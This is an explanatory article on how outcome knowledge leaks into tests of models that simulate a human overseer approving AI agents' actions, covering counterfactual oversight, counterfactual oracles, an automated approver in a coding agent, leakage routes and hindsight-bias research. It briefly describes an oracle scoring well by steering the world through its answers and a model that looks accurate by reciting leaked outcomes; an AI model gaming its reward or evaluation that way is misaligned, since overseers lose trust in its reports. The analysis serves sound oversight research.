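# Look-ahead leakage when validating models that simulate human overseers

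## What is a simulated overseer, and what does it have to get right?

A simulated overseer is a model that predicts how a particular human supervisor would answer a question about a proposed action. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on their own, and they may spend money or delete files to do so. People are interested in simulated overseers because agents raise more questions than a supervisor has time to answer.

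Suppose an agent does the ordering for a small laboratory. It finds a new vendor selling a reagent at 30% below the usual price, provided the laboratory pays for the whole year in advance. Orders of this size normally need approval from the laboratory manager, but she is on a plane. The question goes instead to a model built from her past approvals, refusals and emails. The model predicts that she would say yes, and the agent pays.

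Nobody asks the manager about the order, so the question is a counterfactual query, which is a question that the human did not get and whose answer the model must predict. The decision time is the moment at which the order needs a yes or a no. The outcome is what happens after that and could not have been known at that moment. Suppose the vendor goes bankrupt in the spring with most of the reagent undelivered. Whether the model made a mistake depends on what the manager would have said at the decision time, which the bankruptcy does not show.

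### The human in the counterfactual loop

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, worked out the idea in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay on a website of explanatory articles. Christiano starts from the familiar arrangements. A system can run unsupervised, it can do what a human tells it ("human in the loop"), or it can act while a human watches and may override it ("human on the loop"). The new arrangement works like this:

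1. Whenever the system needs human feedback on an action, it flips a biased coin. Christiano's example rate for heads is 0.001%, or one flip in a hundred thousand.
2. On heads, the system consults the human, who receives the relevant context and gives a real answer.
3. On tails, the system leaves the human alone.
4. Either way, the system predicts what the human would say if the coin came up heads, and it uses that prediction as if it were the human's answer.

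In the last step, the human's real answer gives the predictor something real to predict, but it does not affect the decision at hand, even on heads. This also makes the word "counterfactual" much less mysterious, because as long as the predictor cannot tell how the coin will fall, it only has to make an ordinary conditional forecast of what the human will say given heads.

Christiano's reasons for this approach are that it takes little of the supervisor's time, lets agents act quickly and allows careful judgment. If the supervisor is consulted on one decision in a hundred thousand, a hundred agents making a thousand decisions a day each would produce about one real question a day. The supervisor can spend an hour on it while the agents go on acting within seconds, and people make fewer errors when they have an hour to decide than when they have a moment. The answer can take so long that Christiano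 even imagines a whole electorate as the supervisor.

The rate of questions to the human supervisor shouldn't be zero, partly because a supervisor who never gets a question forgets the job, and partly because the predictor needs data. A sophisticated predictor could learn a lot from indirect evidence. For example, if someone asks the movers to be careful with the boxes, it could infer that they will object to a plan that drops them. A weak predictor may need to consult the supervisor regularly, though many systems can share the answers.

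The alternative would be to write rules in advance, but rules misfire. In Christiano's example, a system that buys any asset it expects to cost more tomorrow may buy one that then gets frozen, or one that brings legal trouble. People also seem reluctant to commit to rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) let participants set standing rules for an agent that could spend money, send messages, delete things and read private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent those decisions back to them one at a time. A simulated overseer could answer these questions without interrupting anyone, but the oversight then depends entirely on the predictor. Christiano says that with a strong predictor, any failure is either a failure of prediction or one that real human oversight would also have let through.

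### Why a few consultations can stand for all the rest

Developers usually use supervised learning, in which they collect examples, have people label them with the correct answers, train a model on them, and deploy it. This method has two weaknesses. Real cases become less like the examples over time, and the examples contain accidental patterns that do not hold elsewhere. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano describes a remedy called counterfactual oversight. People label a random subset of the cases that arise in actual use, and the model keeps training on them. Cases are randomly chosen for labeling only after the model has answered them.

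The order of events does the work. Write *x* for the query, *a* for the model's answer, and *C* = 1 for heads. If the coin falls after *a* is fixed and independently of everything else, then consulted and unconsulted cases have the same mixture of queries and answers, and so

E[error | *C* = 1] = E[error | *C* = 0].

On the right-hand side, "error" means disagreement with the answer the human would have given if asked. We can measure only the left-hand side. If a laboratory manager looked only at orders above some price, or only at orders that drew complaints, we could learn little from her answers about the orders she never saw.

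A closely related construction comes from work on oracles, AI systems that can do nothing except answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worried that an oracle could score well by influencing the world through its answers. Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only in rare "erasure events", when no human sees its answer and an automated system later compares that answer with the facts. The reward is

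*R* = *I*<sub>E</sub> · *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *o* is the oracle's answer, *F* is the quantity in question, and *I*<sub>E</sub> equals 1 in an erasure event and 0 otherwise. *S* is a proper scoring rule, a formula that pays best on average when the forecaster reports its true expectation; minus the squared error is one example. The oracle's best answer is then E(*F* | *E*), the expected value of *F* in a world where nobody read the prediction.

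Their small experiment shows why that condition matters. A simple neural network learned to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When its prediction was erased before anyone saw it, a company earned its base profit. When the prediction was public, the company earned 70% of its base profit plus 60% of the predicted profit, so a company with a base profit of 6 and a prediction of 6 earned 7.8. The network's error fell to zero in the erased cases and stayed well above zero in the public ones, as it should have, because the network was predicting what companies would earn if nobody saw its predictions. An oracle rewarded for accuracy in the public cases would drift towards predicting 10.5 for the same company, the only prediction that would match the resulting profit.

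Wei Dai, a writer on AI alignment, connects the two proposals in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. In Dai's version, "erasure" means that the current case has been randomly selected for training. This restatement also shows that random selection alone doesn't secure the guarantee, because the model's answer must not influence the label. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) give the standard example of this failure in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*. A system predicts stock prices, people trade on its predictions, and the later prices serve as its labels. For a simulated overseer, the equivalent would be a manager who sees the model's "approve" before giving her own view. A second model can cause the same problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid putting an erased question to another oracle, since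 its answer would bring back the influence that the erasure removed.

The model must also keep learning, and it may do badly while it adjusts to a change. Christiano accepts this in a later essay, *low stakes alignment*, but only for settings where no small number of decisions matters much. He aims to keep the total shortfall, compared with a well-behaved model, within the order of *ρk*√*T*, where *T* is the number of decisions, *ρ* is the largest loss a single decision can cause, and *k* is the number of decisions that go by before the model can learn from a given case. The average shortfall per decision then shrinks as *T* grows, but a small average would not help a laboratory that lost its whole budget on one order.

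### The exact target

A simulated overseer has to predict the answer a particular human would give to a query at decision time, using the information available then. We call this the foresight answer and write it as *h*<sub>t</sub>(*q*, *I*<sub>t</sub>), where *q* is the query, *I*<sub>t</sub> is the information available at decision time *t*, and *h*<sub>t</sub> is the human's way of answering at that time.

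In the bankrupt vendor example, the manager's decision differs from the answer that turned out to be right, which was to refuse. Sensible supervisors approve some purchases that go wrong and turn down some that would have gone well. A faithful model of the manager has to reproduce the manager's decisions, including the unlucky ones.

It also differs from the answer the manager would give today. If asked in June, she may say that she would never prepay a company she had not heard of. This is a hindsight answer, given with knowledge of the outcome, and psychologists have long found that such knowledge shifts people's judgments. She may also have changed her mind for reasons unrelated to the vendor, such as a tighter budget.

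Medical ethicists draw the same distinctions when they try to predict what patients who can no longer decide for themselves would choose. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) separates three questions: what a patient would have decided (the "counterfactual question"), what the patient's later self would endorse or regret, and what is in the patient's best interests. It discusses Hannah, a girl with a failing heart who refused a transplant at 12, later changed her mind, and at 18 was glad that she had. If someone tested a model of the 12-year-old against the views of the 18-year-old, the prediction "she will refuse" would count as an error, even though she did refuse at 12. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) adds that even when patients recover and can speak for themselves, nobody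 can be sure that they say what they would have said before.

"The information then available" also needs care, because it cannot mean everything that anyone knew. If the vendor's accounts were public but the manager would never have opened them, a tester has to decide whether they belong in the file and then treat every case the same way. The definition does allow time to think, such as the minutes or hours of deliberation that Christiano wants from the consulted human. The manager could think for a week about a file with nothing added after the decision date.

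### Where such models exist

Models that stand in for a human approver are already widely used, at least for programming. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has an "auto mode" in which a language model reviews the agent's riskier actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this reviewer as "a substitute for a human approver". Auto mode became the default on several subscription plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The reviewer is closely related to a simulated overseer but isn't quite one, because it judges whether the user authorized an action instead of predicting one named person's reply.

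Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, so a model that always said yes would match their clicks 97% of the time. In an experiment that inserted one plainly dangerous command into each session, human testers stopped it in 143 of 1,053 cases, while auto mode blocked it in 937. These figures suggest that predicting a reflexive click is different from predicting a considered answer, which is what Christiano's scheme aims to predict.

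The closest published match is probably the permission assistant in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It predicts whether a person would let an agent share a given piece of data, based on that person's earlier decisions and those of similar people. In a study with 205 participants, it predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, compared with 66.9% when it had no history for the person. The participants judged written scenarios, so no real outcomes could have influenced their answers. *TellOnce* (2026) tested whether a simulated user could predict when each of five AI researchers would step in to correct a coding agent during real work. The 790 test points included 357 real corrections, and the simulation identified the preference behind about two-thirds of those corrections.

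Simulated overseers belong to a broader family called digital twins. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) defines a digital twin as a representation of one specific person, based on a substantial record of that person's responses. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built simulations of 1,052 American adults from interviews and surveys, and asked the same people the same questions again two weeks later. On items from a large social survey, the human ceiling, which is how often people give the same answer when asked the same question twice, was 79.5%.

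A model can score above the human ceiling. For example, someone who says yes at random nine times in ten agrees with themselves on 82% of repeats (0.9² + 0.1²), while a model that always predicts yes is right 90% of the time. Even so, a score far above the ceiling is a reason to investigate where the extra accuracy came from.

### Answers that arrive late

When describing the coin, Christiano mentions in passing that the human's feedback can come "long after the decision". The delay gives the supervisor time to think, but she can also learn about later events in that time. If the laboratory manager gets to the reagent order in June, she will have heard about the bankruptcy.

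Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle must wait for its target, an event such as a company's profit, and the wait does no harm. A simulated overseer's target is a person's answer, and waiting can change that answer. Selecting cases at random does not prevent this. Suppose the manager answers every consulted query three months late. The consulted cases are still a fair sample and the equation above still holds, but both sides now measure error against answers given in hindsight. The model learns to forecast what she will say once she knows how things went. If 60% of such vendors fail, and the model can infer this while the manager cannot, it may predict "no" for an order that she would have approved on the day.

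A high score against hindsight answers does not show that the agent kept within what its supervisor would have permitted, which is what a supervisor's approval is supposed to establish. Hindsight answers could still work well for producing a cautious agent, because they push the model toward noticing conditions that people would have objected to had they seen them coming. For Christiano, the system's ability to use its own foresight in this way is part of the scheme's appeal.

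Christiano also proposes a direct test, which is to record the context of a decision and then see whether a machine or a human better predicts the result of long deliberation about it. The record helps only if the people deliberating see nothing else. The same condition applies to the model when it is tested on past cases, because news of the bankruptcy may by then be in its training data or in the file it reads. Look-ahead leakage is any route, including a supervisor who answers late, by which the outcome or other information from after the decision time affects a model's test score.

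## How can knowledge of outcomes make a simulated overseer look accurate?

Suppose somebody tests the model of the laboratory manager in June, using 500 orders from the past year. The model reads a description of each order and answers yes or no, and the tester compares its answer with the manager's. By June everyone in the laboratory knows which vendors delivered. The test works only if that knowledge doesn't affect the model's answers, the manager's answers or the choice of orders.

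A little notation helps here, in addition to the query *q* and the information *I*<sub>t</sub> available at the decision time:

- *y*, the outcome, which is either good or bad
- *f* = *h*<sub>t</sub>(*q*, *I*<sub>t</sub>), the foresight answer
- *g* = *h*<sub>u</sub>(*q*, *I*<sub>u</sub>), the hindsight answer, which the manager gives at a later time *u*, when *I*<sub>u</sub> includes *y*
- *a*, the model's answer

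The tester wants to know how often *a* = *f* will hold for new orders, which have no outcome yet, but a carelessly designed test measures how often *a* = *g* holds for old orders.

### Six routes

Outcomes can affect the score in at least six ways:

1. The model's training data. The language model behind the simulation trained in May on news that included the vendor's bankruptcy, and the tester asks it about the January order.
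2. Documents or stored cases that the model receives during the test. The model searches the manager's emails and finds one from April complaining about the missing reagent.
3. Human answers collected after the outcome. The manager fills in her answer in June.
4. The wording of queries written afterwards. An assistant who writes up the January order in June mentions that the vendor had never published accounts, which nobody brought up in January.
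5. The choice of cases. The tester takes the orders from a log of complaints, so "no" becomes a good guess for all of them.
6. Repeated tuning on the same test set. A developer tries forty prompts on the same 500 orders and keeps the best, which happens to make the model suspicious of new vendors in a year when several new vendors failed.

### How the outcome reaches the model

Training data can leak an outcome without containing the test case. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, attribute this to a common cause, the later events that both settle the outcome and lead people to write articles about it. A model trained on those articles has information about the outcome. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes the same problem in finance, where training data often contain both the news of a loan and later reports that the share price jumped,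 so the model learns to associate the two. Keeping purchasing files private therefore protects a laboratory less than it might expect, because newspapers can report an outcome such as a bankruptcy even when the order itself is confidential.

Documents supplied during the test can also leak outcomes, even to a model whose training ended long before those outcomes. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, took 393 forecasting questions with known answers and searched Google for pages dated before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the question opened, and for 41% a page gave the answer outright. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. Some sites had updated old pages without changing the date, and others showed recent headlines beside an old article. Pages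 can also reveal an outcome by what they omit. One page had a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 and listed no war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

They then gave a language model different sets of these pages for 93 questions and computed its Brier score (the average squared error of its probabilities, where lower is better). With clean pages it scored 0.242, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by assigning 50% to every question. With strongly leaky pages it scored 0.108. All 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, so this is close to a worst case.

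*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a much milder problem. It estimates that about 1.65% of search results contained some foreknowledge, and checks on its forecasts found no material effect on the scores. Even a low rate per page can affect many questions. If leaks fell at random and each question had a hundred pages of results, 81% of questions would have at least one page with a leak. The harm depends on whether the model uses that page.

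Nobody seems to have run a comparable audit on the records that a simulated overseer would read, but those records could plausibly have the same faults. A vendor database shows each vendor's current status. A store of the manager's "previous decisions" may include decisions made after the order, such as her refusal in May to prepay anyone. Search rankings can also leak later information. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and pages about the city's virology institute appeared prominently. They suspect that the ranking reflects interest that arose only with the pandemic. Similarly, an email search that favors frequently opened messages would rank the correspondence with the bankrupt vendor higher once everyone had gone back to reread it.

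### How the choice and wording of cases give answers away

A model can sometimes deduce the answer to a question from the fact that the question is already being graded. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the grading takes place in 2025 can rule out "yes", since nobody could have confirmed it by then. They found that the date of the test revealed the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and at least 10% in another.

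A simulated overseer can also look accurate because of how the tester selects orders. An order usually has a delivery record only if somebody approved it. If the tester keeps only the orders with a known outcome, the manager will have approved nearly all of them, and a model that always predicts approval will look excellent, even without information about whether the reagent arrived.

Questions written after the outcome is known can also give away the answer. Some forecasting datasets consist of questions that a program generated from later news stories. In one of them, a question is whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a particular street in Detroit. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. Even weak classifiers used such clues to reach over 80% accuracy on yes-or-no questions from that dataset.

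### When the human's own answer leaks

Besides information about what happened after the decision, a test can leak *f* itself, the manager's answer at the time. The order form might carry her initials, or the file might include an email telling the vendor to go ahead. The model can then score close to 100% by copying that answer, whether or not the vendor later failed.

Court cases are the best-studied example because they involve predicting a human decision. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) uses 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, which rules on disputes between workers and employers. Its models used a short summary of each claim's facts to predict who won. The summaries came from judgments that judges had written after deciding. The instructions for the summaries ruled out stating the result, but phrases such as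 "respondents failed to" remained. Human annotators found signs of the result in about a quarter of the test claims.

Watson and colleagues then built a model that could see only 200 suspicious three-word phrases, 4% of the phrases available. It beat doctoral students in employment law who had read the same summaries. But removing those phrases and training a new model from scratch barely lowered the score. The summaries may also contain plenty of legitimate evidence, or the list may have missed some phrases that reveal the outcome. The second explanation is plausible because a language model drew up the list, and two legal reviewers agreed on only 73% of a sample of 30 phrases.

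A model may also remember a ruling from its training data, which requires a different check. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026), a set of tests built from the court registries of six European countries, checks for answers in the input by masking the names of the possible rulings in the text. It checks for memory by comparing decisions from before and after the models' knowledge cutoffs, and finds no sign that the models did better on rulings they could have seen in training. Neither check is complete. The masking, for example, leaves structural hints in place.

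Forecasting has the same problem. Many test questions come from public prediction sites, so a model that matches human forecasters may have found and copied their forecasts. Paleka and colleagues suggest scoring models by how much they improve on the human crowd, so that copying earns no credit. That doesn't work for a simulated overseer, which is supposed to match the human, so the tester has to remove the recorded answer from everything the model can see.

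### When leakage raises the score and when it lowers it

In forecasting, the right answer is the outcome, so leaked outcomes normally help. Zhang and Stadie model the effect as a pull on the forecast. Let *P*<sub>0</sub> be the honest probability that the model would give without the leak, and code the outcome *y* as 1 or 0. The leaky forecast is

*P* = (1 − *w*)*P*<sub>0</sub> + *wy*,

where *w* is the share of the leaked signal that the model uses. The distance to the outcome shrinks by a factor of 1 − *w*, so the squared error shrinks by (1 − *w*)². A model that uses half of the signal gets rid of three quarters of its squared error, and one that uses 30% gets rid of about half. This assumes that leaked information never misleads the model.

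Knowing the outcome improves measured accuracy most on questions where a forecast made without it would have been furthest off. Zhang and Stadie tested this by training two copies of a language model on the same documents, except that only one copy's documents stated how the events turned out. At the highest dose of outcome information, that copy's advantage was about 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest fifth, though its advantage on the hardest fifth was smaller than their formula predicted.

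The same pull toward the outcome can make a simulated overseer less accurate when it is scored against foresight answers. If "approve" is coded as 1 and "refuse" as 0, a model without leaked information that always gives a probability of 70% to the manager's actual answer has a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09. Suppose a leak then moves the model's probability halfway toward the outcome. The error falls to 0.0225 where the manager's answer matched the outcome and rises to 0.4225 where it didn't. If she matched the outcome 60% of the time, the average error is about 0.18, twice what it was. Although the model now predicts vendors better, it predicts the manager less accurately because it no longer reproduces her mistakes.

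Against hindsight answers, the same pull earns credit wherever the manager has revised a mistake to fit the outcome.

Comparing two people simulated by the same leaky model cancels the effect of leakage only if the leakage shifts both of their answers equally. In *Who Saw It Coming?*, Stevanović (2026) has a language model play an experienced economist and a young one, each forecasting American inflation for 2021, and assumes that any knowledge of later inflation shifts both forecasts by the same amount. In Zhang and Stadie's model, the effect would not cancel, because leakage pulls each forecast toward the actual outcome and moves the more distant forecast further. If the forecasts without leakage were 5% and 3%, actual inflation was 7% and *w* was one half, the forecasts would become 6% and 5%, and the gap would shrink from two points to one. Similarly, two simulated managers, one cautious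 and one bold, would look more alike than they are.

### A test that picks the wrong model

This example uses invented numbers to show how badly a test can go wrong. It assumes that outcomes are good half the time and that the tester can find out how refused orders would have gone. The manager's foresight answers match the outcome in 60% of cases, meaning that she approved an order that went well or refused one that would have gone badly. In hindsight she revises half of her mismatches and changes nothing else, so her hindsight answers match the outcome in 80% of cases.

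Two models take the test. The reciter has seen the outcomes, and it answers "approve" when the outcome was good and "refuse" when it was bad. The honest model has no knowledge of outcomes. It agrees with the manager's foresight answers 75% of the time, and its errors are independent of how things turned out and of which answers she later revises. Out of 100 cases, the numbers of agreements are:

| Cases | Manager's answer | Reciter, foresight | Reciter, hindsight | Honest, foresight | Honest, hindsight |
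|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Matched the outcome | 60 | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| 20 | Mismatched, and she keeps it | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 20 | Mismatched, and she revises it | 0 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 100 | All cases | 60 | 80 | 75 | 65 |

The last row of cases distorts the test result. The honest model correctly predicted 15 of the manager's original answers there, but the test now counts all 15 as errors. The model gets credit only for the five original answers it predicted incorrectly.

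The reciter matches 80% of the hindsight answers, and the honest model matches 65%. When both are scored against foresight answers, the reciter drops to 60% and the honest model rises to 75%. The reciter does even worse in actual use, because a new order has no outcome to recite. It can only guess, and since the manager approves half of all orders, its guesses agree with her 50% of the time. The honest model still agrees with her 75% of the time, so a laboratory that relied on the hindsight test would install the less accurate model.

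It doesn't take this much revision to mislead the tester. Write *p* for the share of foresight answers that match the outcome, *c* for the honest model's agreement with foresight answers, and *r* for the share of all answers that the manager revises. The reciter agrees with *p* + *r* of the hindsight answers and the honest model agrees with *c* − (2*c* − 1)*r*, so the reciter wins when

*r* > (*c* − *p*) / 2*c*.

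With *p* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.75, the threshold is 10%, so the two models would tie if the manager changed only a tenth of her answers, or a quarter of her mismatches. Experiments on hindsight can test whether people revise that often.

Real models are more likely to fall between these two. If a model repeats the known outcome in a share *w* of cases and makes an honest prediction in the rest, it agrees with 65 + 15*w* percent of the hindsight answers. In use, it has to guess in those *w* cases, so it agrees with 75 − 25*w* percent of the manager's answers. A developer who keeps whichever version scores best on the hindsight test will therefore keep making the product worse.

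Some testers may ignore the manager's answers and check whether the actions the model approved went well. This rewards the reciter even more, because all of its approvals go well, compared with 55% of the honest model's. A perfect copy of the manager would score only 60%, because that is how often her own approvals go well.

Using true foresight answers mostly removes the advantage of reciting outcomes, but there are exceptions. If the manager is so shrewd that her foresight answers match the outcome 90% of the time, the reciter matches 90% of her answers and beats an honest model that matches 75%. A model can also use the outcome as a clue to what she said. In the example above, a good outcome makes it 60% likely that she approved. If the honest model combined that clue correctly with its own forecast, its yes-or-no answers would stay the same, but its average squared error would fall slightly,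 from 0.188 to 0.182. Outcomes therefore still need to be kept from the model when it is tested against foresight answers.

A tester can look for leakage by splitting the cases according to whether the manager's foresight answer matched the outcome. The honest model scores 75% in both groups. The reciter scores 100% where she was right and 0% where she was wrong, while a model that copies her recorded answer scores 100% in both. Real differences will be smaller, and an honest model may also predict her mistakes less accurately, so a gap between the groups is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove leakage.

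### A formal condition for no leakage

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, work out when a language model's score on a sample reflects its performance on the population that the researcher cares about. Number the texts by *i*. Let *D*<sub>i</sub> = 1 if the tester's sample contains text *i*, and *T*<sub>i</sub> = 1 if the model's training data contain it, with *t*<sub>i</sub> as the value that *T*<sub>i</sub> actually took. The model's prediction is *m*(*i*), the correct answer is *Y*<sub>i</sub>, and ℓ measures the error. Under some technical assumptions about sampling, the score generalizes if and only if

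E[ Σ<sub>i</sub> *D*<sub>i</sub> · ( Pr(*T*<sub>i</sub> = *t*<sub>i</sub> | *D*<sub>i</sub> = 1) / Pr(*T*<sub>i</sub> = *t*<sub>i</sub>) − 1 ) · ℓ(*Y*<sub>i</sub>, *m*(*i*)) ] = 0.

The part in parentheses measures how much we learn about the training data from knowing that the tester picked text *i*. If we learn nothing, that part is zero, and so is the whole sum. If the tester tends to pick texts that the model trained on, and the model makes smaller errors on those, the score is too good. Ludwig and colleagues compare this to omitted-variable bias, the error in a statistical estimate from leaving out a relevant factor.

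They describe three ways to meet the condition. A tester can use a model whose weights were published before the test documents existed, use confidential documents that never entered any training data, or draw a random sample from a known collection. Each needs some care when the model simulates an overseer.

If the tester draws 500 orders at random from last year's 5,000, the draw does not depend on what the model trained on, so the condition holds, but only for last year's orders. The reciter's 80% would carry over to the other 4,500 because it has seen their outcomes too. The laboratory wants to know about next year's orders. The sample is not a random draw from those, and the model cannot have seen their outcomes as it has the sample's.

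As already mentioned, news about the vendor is public even when the files are confidential. The condition helps here only if *T*<sub>i</sub> records whether the training data contained anything that reveals the outcome of order *i*, not just whether it contained the text of the order. This reading is stricter than the original and much harder to check.

Using a model whose weights were published before any of the orders or their outcomes solves the training problem. It does not address an April email in the file or the choice of *Y*<sub>i</sub>. If the tester enters hindsight answers as *Y*<sub>i</sub>, the condition can hold and the score will still accurately estimate the wrong quantity. Ludwig and colleagues conclude that researchers who simulate human subjects still need real answers from some people to correct the model's errors. For a simulated overseer, those answers have to be foresight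 answers.

A broader condition, "non-interference", comes from computer security. A program satisfies it if changing its secret inputs never changes its public outputs. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026) applies this condition to tests of trading systems by treating the future as the secret input. If two histories are identical up to time *t* and differ afterwards, the system must make the same decision at *t* in both. For the reagent order, the model would have to give the same answer whether the vendor later delivered on time or went bankrupt.

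Fonseca's proofs cover only the software, but the same idea applies to the rest of the test. The manager's scored answer should be the same in both worlds. This is true of *f*, but not of *g* whenever the bankruptcy changes her mind. The order should also be in the sample in both worlds, which it wouldn't be if the tester took cases from a log of complaints.

A tester can try part of this by editing the file to say that the vendor delivered, then running the model again. If the answer changes, there is a leak, but there may be one even if it doesn't. Fonseca planted 33 leaks in trading software, and a detector that compared two runs in this way missed 18 of them. A program that checked the code's structure caught all 33 but also raised some false alarms. Even a perfect check of the code cannot rule out leakage through training, because the model's weights may already contain news of the bankruptcy.

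## How far do people's judgments change once they know the outcome?

In the example above, the test picked the wrong model once the manager revised more than a tenth of her answers to fit the outcome. Nobody seems to have measured how often supervisors of AI agents do this. The closest evidence comes from about fifty years of psychology experiments in which some people judge an event or decision knowing how it ended and others judge it without knowing.

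### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975. He had students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimate the probability of each of four possible endings. He first told some of the students which ending had supposedly happened, and he varied that ending between groups. In all 24 comparisons, students who had been told that an ending happened gave it a higher average probability than those who had not. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points.

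That rise may not be a mistake, because an outcome can teach people something about the situation. If the Gurkhas won, their position may have been stronger than the account suggested. In his second experiment, Fischhoff ruled out this explanation by asking 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than people who did not know it. A tester who asks the laboratory manager in June what she would have said in January is giving her the same task.

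Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports a close replication with 890 people that found an average effect of *d* = 0.60. Here *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered replication with 431 people in Brazil, meaning that the researchers published their plan before collecting data. They found no significant difference between judgments made with and without knowing the outcome, and an exploratory analysis that combined all the comparisons gave *d* = 0.12.

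FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page from a group that promotes reproducible research, lists one successful replication and two failed ones. The two failures may be the same experiment, because both added questions about depressive symptoms and their summaries give the main result in nearly identical words. Hindsight bias probably exists in this kind of task, but a tester can't assume it will be any particular size.

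### Outcome bias

Fischhoff's students estimated probabilities, while an overseer judges whether someone should take an action. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, studied how people evaluate a decision when they already know the odds the decision-maker faced. In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

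Twenty students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Knowing the result should have made no difference, because the students had all the information the physician had. Even so, they rated decisions that succeeded 0.70 points higher on average than identical decisions that failed, an effect called outcome bias. The effect is probably larger than this, because each student saw both versions, and many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it.

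Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The physician's decision got an average rating of 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed (*d* = 1.10). When the patient made the decision, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90 (*d* = 0.77). These are large effects, but the average stayed above zero in every group, so people still leaned towards calling the decision correct. Similarly, a manager could think much less of an order after the bankruptcy and still say that she would have approved it. Ratings are therefore likely to be more contaminated than yes-or-no answers.

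Neither study included a group that didn't learn the outcome, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from people marking down failures and how much from people giving credit for successes. For the simulated overseer, that split determines which of the manager's answers are most likely to be wrong.

Hindsight bias and outcome bias can occur together. The manager may believe that the vendor's bankruptcy was likely all along, and she may also think worse of the order simply because it failed. Baron and Hershey suspected that hindsight bias contributes to outcome bias in everyday life. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, found instead that the two affect evaluations independently. If so, reminding the manager in June of the January odds would help only with hindsight bias.

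The wording of the question matters too. "Was this a good order?" is a request for an evaluation, and most people seem to think an evaluation should take the result into account. When Aiyer and colleagues asked participants whether it should, the average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". "Would you have approved this order on January 12, with this file in front of you?" is at least a question about the judgment someone would have made before knowing the outcome.

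### A precaution judged before and after a flood

The experiment closest to an overseer's task comes from law. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked 76 Stanford students about a city that had built a drawbridge. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the bridge in winter, when it was otherwise unused. Without an operator, ice or debris might get stuck under the bridge and cause a flood that would do about $1 million of damage. The operator was therefore worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

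All the students listened to a half-hour recording with slides. 25 of them heard a planning hearing held before the city decided whether to have an operator, and the other 51 heard a trial held after the city had decided against one and a flood had damaged a bakery. The same six witnesses gave nearly the same evidence in both. One testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge. Students who heard the trial were instructed to judge the probability of a flood from what the city knew when it made its decision.

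At the hearing, 24% of the students wanted to hire the operator, while at the trial, 57% held the city liable for not hiring one. If the two groups were otherwise alike, and nobody changed in the opposite direction, about 43% of those who would not have hired an operator changed their judgment after the flood.

A shift of this size could bring the manager close to the threshold for the wrong model winning, which was revising a quarter of her mismatches. Suppose that half of her mismatches are approvals that went badly and half are refusals of orders that would have gone well. If she revised 43% of the approvals and none of the refusals, she would revise about 22% of her mismatches, just short of the threshold. Revising even a few of the refusals could take her past it. This is a rough guide, because it applies a result about students and a bridge to a manager and her vendors.

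The samples were also small, and the setting may explain some of the difference, because a trial, unlike a planning hearing, is partly about blame. Students who favored the operator gave similar flood probabilities at the hearing and at the trial (about 16% and 18%), so some may have reached a verdict first and picked a number to fit it. Nobody judged the city after a winter without a flood, so the experiment can't show how much more lenient good outcomes make people.

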